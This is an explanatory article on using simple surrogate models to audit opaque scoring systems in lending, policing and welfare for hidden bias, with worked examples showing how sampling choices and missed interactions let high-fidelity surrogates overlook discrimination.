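# Auditing black-box systems with simple surrogate models: what the results show about hidden bias and what they miss

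## What a surrogate audit is and which questions it is asked to answer

A surrogate audit is a way to examine an automated decision system whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. Lenders, employers and police forces use such systems to score people, and the makers usually keep the details secret. The auditor collects the system's inputs and outputs for a set of cases, then fits a much simpler model to reproduce the outputs as closely as possible. The auditor studies this simple model to draw conclusions about the complex one. In work on discrimination, people want to know whether the decisions depend on race, sex or a proxy for either.

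The weakness of a surrogate audit is that the auditor examines the simple model but draws conclusions about the system. The simple model can agree with the system on nearly every case and still omit the dependence the auditor was looking for.

### The basic terms

In an invented example, a lender buys its credit scores from an outside vendor. The vendor's system takes in each applicant's income, existing debts, payment history, years at the current address and postcode, and returns a score from 0 to 100. The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Neither the lender nor an auditor can look inside the system. A decision system like this is called a black box, meaning that an auditor can see only its inputs and outputs. We write the system as f, so f(x) is the score for an applicant with inputs x.

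A surrogate, g, is a simpler model that the auditor fits to the outputs of f and that a person can read, such as a points table or a short decision tree. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) puts the task this way: given a black box and a dataset, find a comprehensible predictor that mimics the black box and from which people can derive an account of its logic. For scores, the auditor typically picks a family G of readable models (all linear formulas, say) and takes the member with the smallest average squared error:

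$$g = \arg\min_{h \in G} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - h(x))^2\big]$$

Whether anyone repaid a loan appears nowhere in this formula. The surrogate learns from the vendor's scores alone. (Engineers use the same word for something different: as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, explain, their surrogates are fast emulators of slow simulations, and those emulators are often opaque themselves.)

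The formula averages over a set of cases, and the choice of set separates two kinds of surrogate. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) defines a global surrogate as one that approximates the black box on the whole training dataset, and a local surrogate as one that approximates it in the neighbourhood of a single case. Auditors without the training data use whatever population they have. For the lender, a global surrogate might cover all of last year's applicants, while a local one would cover only cases close to one refused applicant.

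The best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), alters the inputs slightly, collects the black box's outputs and fits a small model to them. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, tried it on a model of mortgage default. For one borrower, the black box gave a default probability of 1 and the local surrogate gave 0.99. This close match doesn't show that the surrogate would be accurate for other borrowers. Islam and colleagues add that there is no agreement on how large the neighbourhood around a case should be, and that two nearby cases sometimes get very different explanations.

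Fidelity is the measure of how closely g reproduces f. For yes-or-no decisions it is the share of cases on which the two agree: if the lender has 9,000 applicants and the surrogate reaches the same decision on 8,550, fidelity is 95%. For scores, auditors usually report R squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

which equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than giving everyone the average score. Researchers also compute fidelity separately for each class of outcome or within a neighbourhood, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records, and an auditor of discrimination has good reason to do the same for each group of people, since one overall figure can hide a poor match for a minority.

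A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions may not lawfully or properly depend on. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is the usual example, because in a segregated city it strongly predicts ethnic origin. A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions or in the average score.

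### Why auditors fit surrogates

The most common reason for using a surrogate is that the vendor keeps its system secret. An auditor with free access to the system could change one applicant's postcode, resubmit the application and see whether the score changed. But Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) point out in *Distill-and-Compare* that commercial vendors often refuse unrestricted querying, and are even less willing to release the model or its training data. Outsiders can sometimes get a file of past cases with their scores. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the data for its disputed study of COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, through a public records request to a county that used it. An auditor can fit a surrogate to such a file without querying the system.

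Even with full access to a model, auditors would still need a readable account of it, because seeing the parameters of a network that has thousands of them does not make it easier to follow. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes.

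The technique comes from work in the 1990s on extracting rules and trees from neural networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queried a trained network and used its outputs to grow a decision tree with at most 15 branching points. On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. TREPAN needed only the network's outputs, whereas many earlier extraction methods needed a network with a special design or special training. Craven and Shavlik noted that it could work on other opaque systems too. They wanted to give users confidence in trained networks and to help scientific discovery, and its use in discrimination audits came later.

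Official bodies now ask for explanations as well. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on case C-203/22, describes a case similar to that of the invented lender. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm does not meet that duty, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. In its fuller reasoning, the Court added that a company must explain even a complex system, and that one claiming trade secrets must give the material to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much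 the customer may see. For finance, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who give their own views and not the Bank's, report that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. They also describe 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which an insurer's use of a complex system could depend on its also using tools such as LIME and acknowledging their limits. Those limits matter for the Court's test too, because a surrogate describes the principles "actually applied" only as far as it matches the black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithful explanations and plausible but misleading ones among the known failures of such tools.

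### Two gaps

Every surrogate audit involves three things: the world (here, who repays), the black box and the surrogate. That leaves two gaps. Suppose y is an applicant's actual repayment record, put on the same scale as the score. Then

$$y - g(x) = \big[y - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - g(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the black box's error about the world. The second is the residual, the part of the black box's output that the surrogate fails to reproduce. Fitting a surrogate makes the residuals small but doesn't change the first bracket. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* similarly distinguishes surrogates, whose target is another model, from ordinary scientific models, whose target is in the world.

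*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R squared of 0.92, which many auditors would accept. Against the real costs, the network reached 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate even did worse than a linear model trained directly on the costs, which reached 0.78. These are single figures from one dataset, and a richer surrogate might have kept more of the network's accuracy, but they show that high fidelity to a model does not guarantee accurate predictions.

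The same confusion can turn a correct description of a model into a false belief about people. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had an AI system describe models that predict how stroke patients fare. Its surrogates matched the models closely, with a mean R squared of 0.976. But of 601 unexpected relationships it found in the models without planted faults, only 11% held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables. If the lender's surrogate takes points off for a certain postcode, that is evidence that the vendor's system does so, but not that people who live there default more often.

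Tan and colleagues address the first gap by fitting two readable models of the same form to the same cases, one to the black box's scores and one to the actual outcomes. They tried this on a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The released data had 16 inputs. The police said that the score used eight of them, and race and sex were among the other eight. The model of the score gave those other eight no importance, while the model of outcomes gave them some. An auditor who had fitted only the outcomes could easily have concluded that the score relied on those inputs.

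### Five claims an audit may have to support

People who commission an audit tend to ask whether the system is biased. That question covers at least five different claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another. About the lender, an auditor might have to support any of these:

1. Direct use: the system takes a protected attribute, such as sex, as an input.
2. Proxy reliance: the system relies on an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a protected attribute.
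3. Raw disparity: approval rates or average scores differ between groups.
4. Adjusted disparity: they still differ among applicants who are alike in the factors that may legitimately count.
5. No hidden bias: the system contains no improper dependence of any kind.

The best evidence of whether a system directly uses an attribute such as sex is its list of inputs. A surrogate gives indirect evidence. In the Chicago case, the surrogate's results agreed with what the police had said, which is reassuring about the method, but a surrogate can be wrong in either direction. If the vendor's system uses an input that differs between men and women and is missing from the auditor's file, a surrogate that includes sex may give weight to it even though the system never receives it. A surrogate may also show no average effect of sex when the system uses sex only in combination with another input.

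To show proxy reliance, an auditor has to establish that the output depends on the input and that the input carries information about the group. Somebody also has to judge whether the input has a proper use of its own. Income, for example, carries information about sex, but few people would forbid a lender to look at it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) starts from a definition under which a single decision is biased if every sufficient explanation of it includes a protected attribute. Under a definition like that, one applicant's refusal can be biased even if the averages over all applicants look unremarkable, so statistics for the whole population cannot rule out bias in a single decision.

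An auditor can measure raw disparity by counting decisions, without a surrogate. Suppose that 6,000 men and 3,000 women applied for loans, and the lender approved 4,200 of the men and 1,800 of the women. The approval rates are 70% and 60%, so the disparity is 10 percentage points. The auditor has to know each applicant's sex and the lender's decision, but not how the system works. Fitting a surrogate here can only make the answer worse, because it replaces the real decisions with approximate ones.

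Adjusted disparity takes more work, and a judgement that no model can supply. Split the same applicants by income:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 3,200 of 4,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Lower income | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| All | 4,200 of 6,000 (70%) | 1,800 of 3,000 (60%) |

The difference between the sexes disappears within each income band, so the adjusted disparity is zero if income is a legitimate factor. If the two income bands were instead two groups of postcodes, and the two sexes were two ethnic groups, the arithmetic would be the same, but postcode would look like a proxy for ethnicity. Auditors cannot determine from statistics which factors are legitimate, so when they report an adjusted figure they should say who chose the factors and why. A table is enough for two bands, but with a dozen factors the auditor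 needs some model of the scores, and a surrogate can be that model.

Clients most want to hear that a system has no hidden bias, but this is the claim a surrogate is least able to support. Suppose the vendor's system refuses applicants who are new to their address and live in a few particular postcodes, where most newcomers belong to one ethnic minority. The rule turns away 90 of the 9,000 applicants who would otherwise have passed. A points table that scores each input separately cannot represent a rule that depends on two inputs together. If it copied everything else perfectly, it would still agree with the system on 8,910 of these 9,000 applicants, a fidelity of 99%. The rule is an undetected correlation, meaning a dependence on a group or its proxy that exists in the system but does not show in the surrogate. An auditor who finds nothing in the table against newcomers in those postcodes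 and declares the system unbiased gives the lender false reassurance, and the high fidelity makes that reassurance more convincing.

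## Collecting the inputs and outputs

Before fitting a surrogate, an auditor of the invented lender needs a set of applicants' inputs and the score the vendor's system gave each applicant. The lender can provide a file of past applications, or the vendor can let the auditor submit new ones and record the scores. Either way, the auditor can miss the rule against newcomers in certain postcodes by collecting too few of the cases it decided. The rule decided 90 of 9,000 cases, so a random sample of 500 would contain about five, and no surrogate could learn much from so few.

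### A file of past decisions, or the freedom to query

A fixed file covers real people in their real proportions, often with a record of what happened to them later. Auditors can get one without the vendor's help through public records requests or court orders. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes an audit that relied on court orders. Some auditors get much less data. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of past decisions by group when it examined a fraud detection system for childcare allowances. Those tables served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings, but auditors cannot fit a surrogate to group totals.

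An auditor working from a file of past decisions cannot see how the system would have treated the same applicant at a different address. If nearly everyone in a postcode has a low income, the file has too few rows to separate the effect of postcode from that of income, and the auditor cannot add more. Somebody else also chose which people and columns to include.

An auditor who can query the system doesn't face these limits. Within the number of queries the vendor allows, they can submit newcomers from every postcode at every income, or change one input at a time. But invented applicants never repay or default, so the auditor cannot compare the system's outputs with real outcomes. The auditor must also supply every input the system expects.

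Zaccour and colleagues simulated missing inputs, using one model of reoffending in Georgia and one of public health insurance in New York. If the file already held the model's predictions, deleting other columns did not change the measured disparity. If the auditor had to obtain predictions by querying the model or rebuilding it, missing inputs pushed estimates of large disparities towards zero. For the insurance model, the estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed only two or three of the least important inputs. Blank entries concentrated in the disadvantaged group also shrank estimates of large disparities and created apparent disparities where none existed. An auditor with an incomplete file should therefore ask for the recorded outputs rather than try to regenerate them.

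Those outputs should be scores, if the system produces them. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 59 and one who scores 5, and a file of decisions doesn't show the difference between them. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measures how much this missing detail matters to an auditor who examines cases one by one and stops when the evidence is sufficient. For one model, the auditor needed 2,349 cases on average with decisions alone and 708 with the model's raw scores. However, a gap in scores is only a proxy for a gap in approvals.

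For measuring a disparity, access to the system's internals seems to matter less than the number of queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and used a separate trained network to estimate the gap between two groups in each classifier. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. Giving that network access to the classifiers' internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy systems with five inputs, and the study tested estimates of the gap's size, not its cause.

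### Choosing the audit sample

A surrogate is fitted to the cases in the audit sample, so whoever picks the cases decides where the surrogate will be accurate. A vendor could hide the lender's problem by leaving out a few postcodes, and could do so unintentionally. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers, with 63% of one gender applying for a job and only 23% of the other. A file of applicants represents that population poorly, and Hansen and Loftus warn that an auditor who doesn't know how people got into the file may miss unfairness. The auditor should choose the sample, or at least set the rule for drawing it and see how many cases each exclusion removes.

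An auditor who can query a model freely still faces this problem, because they have to choose whose data to send. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In California, the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by 0.01. When they audited the same model with the population of another state, their estimate of this gap was off by about 0.13 on average. They also proved that the error can be as large as the distance between the two populations, defined as the largest difference between them in the share of people who fit any one description.

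Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' remedy is for the vendor to release artificial records that imitate its real cases and the model's predictions, with noise added to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators of artificial data and concluded that such data should not replace real data in fairness audits, since all four understated the disparities and one showed equal treatment regardless of the real disparity. The two findings are compatible, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues force two of their generators to preserve the relationship between group, outcome and prediction, which an auditor needs to measure a gap. Beyond that, those generators preserve only the relationships within 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns. The lender's rule involves three columns at once (postcode, time at the address and score), so there is no guarantee that the artificial records would reproduce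 it. Artificial records of this kind may be good enough for counting decisions, but they are a poor basis for a surrogate.

The sample also has to be large enough, and the number that matters is the size of the smallest group. Zaccour and colleagues found estimates unreliable below about 1,000 cases. With a true gap of 7 percentage points, more than 10% of their samples of 1,000 pointed to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one, and at 500 cases the figure was 25%. For a simple comparison of approval rates, a standard formula gives the number of applicants needed from each group:

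$$n \approx \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here p is the typical approval rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants are chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With an approval rate near 65% and a difference of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,400 people per group.

A purely random sample must contain 140,000 people to include 1,400 from a group that makes up 1% of applicants. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) concludes more generally that, under proportional sampling, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases requires a sample a hundred times as large as auditing that group separately, and that an overall audit of ordinary size provides no evidence about the group. Real datasets are much smaller than this. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting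 a gap of 0.05 in error rates requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Auditors oversample small groups, taking more of their members than a random draw would include. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, took half of every set of queries from each of two groups. Oversampling matters even more for a surrogate than for a count of approvals, because the fitting formula averages the squared errors over all cases. A group with 2% of the cases has 2% of the weight, so the surrogate can get that group's scores badly wrong with little effect on the average error.

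Oversampling distorts the overall figures, so the auditor has to keep a weight for each case, equal to the group's size in the population divided by its size in the sample. An auditor who draws 1,500 men and 1,500 women from the lender's 6,000 male and 3,000 female applicants gives each man a weight of 4 and each woman a weight of 2. Any figure that describes all applicants needs these weights. Using them to fit the surrogate, however, would let the majority group dominate again, so it makes sense to fit it both with and without them and compare the results.

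With a fixed file, the auditor can balance the groups only by keeping every member of the small group and dropping some of the large one, which adds no information. Balancing by ethnicity alone also doesn't produce many newcomers in the lender's few postcodes, so the auditor has to think of suspicious combinations in advance and sample those too. Even with equal numbers, the surrogate may match the black box more accurately for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5% between groups in how accurately global surrogates matched the black box, and the group with the worst match was not always the smallest.

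### Why the file needs the protected attribute

The auditor needs data on race and sex even if the vendor truthfully says that its system never receives them. Without those columns, the auditor cannot calculate disparities, check the surrogate's fidelity for each group, or distinguish proxies from the surrogate's other inputs.

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The rule used three inputs, which were type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. An auditor could have reproduced it almost exactly with a small points table, but the table would have contained nothing about ethnic origin. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, added group totals from Statistics Netherlands. These showed that students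 with a non-European migration background were labelled high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff picked them for home visits 6.2 times as often. Even a perfect surrogate of the score would have missed the difference between those two figures, because it arose when staff chose whom to check after the scoring.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested how much an auditor could learn without data on students' origin. They used a clustering method that looks for groups of students with unusually high rates of high-risk labels. In one cluster of 35,042 students, many of them in vocational education and living near their parents, 50% were labelled high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two clusters. This showed them which group to examine, but they still needed the official totals to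 estimate that 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

Including the protected attribute as an input to the surrogate as well is more contentious. Tan and colleagues include it on purpose. They argue that if a system does not receive race, any racial bias spreads across the inputs correlated with race, and a surrogate that receives race can show the bias in one place. If the surrogate gives race no weight, they take that as a sign that the system has no racial bias, even through other inputs.

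That last step goes too far, because a zero weight on race means only that race adds nothing to the other columns in the file. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that when an auditor adjusts for every input of a system that does not use race, race will correctly have no effect, although the system may still disadvantage a group. Under the Dutch rule, for example, migration background adds nothing to the prediction of the score once the three inputs are known, yet the rate of high-risk labels was twice as high. A weight that is clearly not zero is more informative, because it points to direct use of race, a proxy missing from the file, or a surrogate too simple to reproduce the other inputs' effects.

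Sometimes nobody has recorded a protected attribute such as race or sex. US law bars lenders from collecting either for most loans other than mortgages, so the platform that Coots and colleagues studied estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. US regulators use the same technique for race. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can make racial disparities look considerably smaller than they are, so a small gap based on estimated attributes is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

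### Distill-and-Compare

Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for an auditor who has a fixed file and no way to query the system. The auditor fits one readable model to the system's scores and another to the real outcomes, then compares the two models input by input. "Distill" is a machine-learning term for training a small model to imitate a large one.

The model of the scores is an ordinary surrogate, so with T cases in the file the auditor minimises the same average squared error as before:

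$$L_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x_t)-g(x_t)\big)^2$$

The outcome model, p, predicts the probability of the event that the score is meant to forecast, such as default. Let y equal 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The auditor minimises the log loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the more confidently wrong it is:

$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[y_t\log p(x_t)+(1-y_t)\log\big(1-p(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

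The published formula lacks the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would favour bad predictions. A predicted default probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the borrower defaults and 2.30 if the borrower repays.

Tan and colleagues used additive models for both the surrogate and the outcome model so that the two could be compared, since one decision tree can't sensibly be subtracted from another. An additive model sums a separate curve for each input, and theirs sometimes included terms for pairs of inputs. The auditor can then subtract the outcome model's curve for age, for example, from the surrogate's. Suppose the lender's surrogate adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for a certain postcode and the outcome model adds 0.1. The difference of 0.4 means that, for this postcode, the odds of default implied by the vendor's score are about one and a half times what the repayment records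 support.

The subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same scale. The Chicago Police score barely tracked outcomes below 350 and then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues first transformed that score and Lending Club's so that each rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They assumed, reasonably, that a higher score should always mean a higher risk, but the surrogate then describes a transformed score that differs somewhat from the one officials saw.

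To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues refitted both the surrogate and the outcome model on many random splits of the file and put a 95% interval around each difference. Each interval applies to one point on a curve, so an auditor who scans dozens of points should expect a few to stand out by chance. A real difference may arise because the black box was trained on few people of that kind, is simpler than the outcome model, or uses inputs that the file lacks. The outcomes can also be biased. Tan and colleagues note that reoffending data may reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

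The method was checked on two scores whose workings were at least partly public. One estimated whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the sight or sound of criminal activity was a further reason, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. When this score was applied to 126,457 records from 2012, each with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other 37 inputs zero. The test was easy because the score was a plain sum and all its inputs were in the records. A linear model reproduced the score just as well as the surrogate did.

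The Chicago Police score was harder because its formula was unknown. The surrogate's weights matched what the police said about which eight inputs they used and which eight they did not, but the surrogate did not fully reproduce the scores. On a scale from 0 to 500, its typical error was 16.5 points even with pairs of inputs included, while a random forest, a more flexible model that people cannot easily read, had a typical error of 14.0. The score evidently contained some structure that the surrogate missed, so the test is better evidence for the list of inputs than for the absence of hidden patterns.

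For the online lender Lending Club, Tan and colleagues had no official account to check against. They used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had reached the end of their term. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The same pattern was much weaker in the surrogate of Lending Club's ratings. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model cautiously and with a delay, which is plausible, though the curves alone cannot confirm it. They could see the pattern only because they had included a term for home ownership and loan year together, since separate curves for the two inputs would have averaged it out.

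### Testing for missing inputs

The comparison is much weaker if the file lacks something important that the black box used. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose the vendor's system uses unpaid phone bills, which are not in the lender's file, and people with unpaid phone bills also default more often. For those applicants, the surrogate will predict too high a score and the outcome model will predict too low a risk of default. Both models will tend to make large errors on the same people. The auditor therefore calculates the size of each model's error for every case and checks whether the two are positively correlated.

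Tan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation only for COMPAS. For Chicago, the correlation was zero or very close to it, and for Lending Club and the stop-and-frisk score, they could not distinguish it from zero.

A positive result can be a false alarm, because two additive models that leave out the same interaction will make large errors on the same cases even if the file is complete. The test does not require readable models, so the auditor can repeat it with a flexible model such as a random forest and see whether the correlation persists.

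A result near zero is easier to misread, because it is evidence against a missing input only if that input both affects the score and predicts the outcome. The test won't detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to repayment, which is the worst kind to miss in a discrimination audit.

Suppose, for example, that the vendor's system takes 20 points off the score of 1% of applicants for a reason that is not in the file and is unrelated to the other inputs or to repayment. The best surrogate takes 0.2 points off everyone, so its error is 19.8 points for the penalised applicants and 0.2 for the rest. The outcome model's errors are no larger for the penalised applicants than for anyone else, because they repay as often as similar people do. The correlation between the two models' errors is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if the penalty were 50 points.

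The penalty would barely lower the surrogate's fidelity either. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, their variance is 400 and the penalty accounts for about 4 of it, so a surrogate that misses only the penalty still has an R squared of 0.99. The auditor's best chance of detecting the penalty is through the protected attribute. If the penalised applicants come mostly from one ethnic group and the file records ethnicity, a surrogate that includes ethnicity can pick up part of the penalty.

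### When scores or outcomes are missing

Distill-and-Compare needs both scores and outcomes, and recent audits of logged decisions have often lacked one or the other. Coots and colleagues had data on 79,251 loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019, including every input to its risk model and each borrower's repayments. The platform withheld the risk scores, so they trained their own model as a stand-in, predicting default from the same inputs, without race or sex. The stand-in underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

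A model fitted to outcomes describes borrowers rather than the lender's system, so Coots and colleagues used interest rates, which rise with the platform's own estimate of risk, to link this result to the platform's actual decisions. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's score had the same errors as the researchers' model. Loans to Black borrowers also earned the lender less, at 7.7% a year compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. On this evidence, the pricing favoured Black borrowers and men relative to their actual risk. When the researchers added race and sex to their model, the errors by group disappeared, but a standard measure of its accuracy rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have seen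 no reason to look further.

The 2019 file contained only loans that the platform had granted, so Coots and colleagues limited their conclusions to pricing. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and pass their test. Past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies. In the Dutch audit, too, Holstege and colleagues had risk scores for 298,882 students but outcomes for only the 3,179 whom officials had investigated, and the random sample was too small to show whether misuse differed by origin.

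Selective labels affect the outcome model in Distill-and-Compare more than the surrogate. The outcome model can be trained only on people who received a loan, so its curves may be wrong for those who did not. The surrogate is trained on the system's scores rather than on outcomes, so it can cover everyone the system scored, as long as the lender kept the inputs and scores of refused applicants.

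## Choosing the form of the surrogate and knowing what it cannot express

Once the file of inputs and scores is ready, the auditor chooses a family of readable models, G. Fitting returns the closest match in G even if no model in G can express the pattern the auditor is looking for, and the auditor cannot tell this from the fitted model alone. Auditors mostly choose among linear models, additive models, short decision trees and rule lists, which differ in which patterns they cannot express.

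### What a linear surrogate estimates

A linear surrogate gives each input one coefficient, so a reader can see at once how many points a year at the same address is worth. With a single input it has the form g(x) = a + bx, and the auditor picks a and b to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-a-bx)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero makes the residuals average zero. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero makes them uncorrelated with x. Solving the two equations gives

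$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},\qquad a=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-b\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

The coefficient b is the slope of the straight line that comes closest to f over the audit sample, and the formula gives a value even when f is far from linear. With several inputs, the same formula gives each coefficient after the auditor subtracts from that input whatever the others linearly predict. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes the coefficient as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines between every pair of cases. Each pair is weighted by the squared distance between its two values of x, so pairs that are further apart count more.

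The slope of a linear surrogate is an average over cases, so it depends on which cases are included. In a worked example from *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the true relationship is x² plus noise. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is flat, but its slope is +1 if x runs from 0 to 1 and −1 if x runs from −1 to 0. Two competent audits of the same system could therefore report opposite effects of age because one used data on younger applicants than the other. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that a straight line tends to fit better over a narrow range, so an auditor with a narrow sample may see high fidelity and have little reason to suspect a curve.

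### Interactions that vanish or shrink

An auditor can usually find a missed curve by plotting the residuals against the input. Interactions are harder to find, and the harm in a discrimination case may lie entirely in one. Suppose the vendor's system computes

$$f = x + 0.25\,s\,z$$

where x is a measure of creditworthiness with variance 1, s is the applicant's group and z is the district. Both s and z equal +1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half, and all three inputs are independent. One unit is worth 20 points on the lender's scale.

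Because the inputs are independent, the group's coefficient in a linear surrogate is Cov(s, f)/Var(s). The variance of s is 1, and the covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\,x]+0.25\,\mathbb{E}[s^2 z]=0+0.25\,\mathbb{E}[z]=0$$

The district's coefficient is zero for the same reason, so the surrogate is just g = x. The variance of f is 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625, so the surrogate's R squared is 1/1.0625, or 0.94. In one district, members of the first group score 0.5 (10 points) higher than equally creditworthy members of the second, and in the other they score 10 points lower. The two gaps cancel in the average. Measuring the raw disparity wouldn't reveal them either, because the groups have the same average score overall.

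Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice, but a surrogate can understate a penalty without one. Suppose the system deducts 0.5 only from the scores of group members who live in a district that holds 10% of applicants, and group and district are again independent. The group's coefficient is then the difference between the two groups' average scores, −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05, which is one tenth of the penalty those applicants receive.

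The rest of the penalty reappears under another name. If the group makes up half of the applicants, the district's coefficient is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the surrogate distributes the penalty like this:

| | Deducted by the system | Deducted by the linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group member in the district | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Anyone else in the district | 0 | 0.225 |
| Group member elsewhere | 0 | 0.025 |
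| Anyone else elsewhere | 0 | −0.025 |

An auditor reading the coefficients would report that everyone loses about 5 points for the district and that group hardly matters. With x as before, the surrogate's R squared is 0.994. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom populations" for fitted averages that describe none of the groups behind them. The one-point difference is such an average, because nine in ten members of the group lose nothing and the tenth loses 10 points. The problem also arises outside discrimination. *Getting explainability right part 2*, a blog post by the technology company Faculty, describes a machine that is certain to fail if its generator and backup generator both fail. A linear explanation gives each generator too little weight, because it has no term for the two failing together.

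### Additive models

Additive models, like those in Distill-and-Compare, allow curves in place of straight lines:

$$g(x)=h_0+h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)+\dots+h_p(x_p)$$

An additive surrogate gives the reader one graph per input, which can bend, flatten or jump. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) tested how well such graphs recover what a neural network has learned. In one test, they trained a network on pneumonia records in which experts had sorted measurements such as breathing rate into bands, then fitted an additive surrogate using the original measurements. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the edges of the bands.

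They also examined a network trained on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO had encouraged modellers to make the output always rise or always fall as each of 16 inputs increased. The surrogate's curves moved in the expected direction for 15 of them, but the curve for months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. When Tan and colleagues varied that input directly in the network, the output rose in 70% of cases. The curve therefore described the network's behaviour correctly for most applicants but could not show that the other 30% were different.

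Allowing curves in the surrogate does not help in the two invented examples. When inputs are independent, the best curve for an input is the average of f at each value of that input, minus the overall average. In f = x + 0.25sz, that average is the same for both groups, so the additive surrogate is again g = x. In the diluted example, an additive surrogate would show the same one-point gap as the linear one, because a straight line can already fit any function of an input with only two values.

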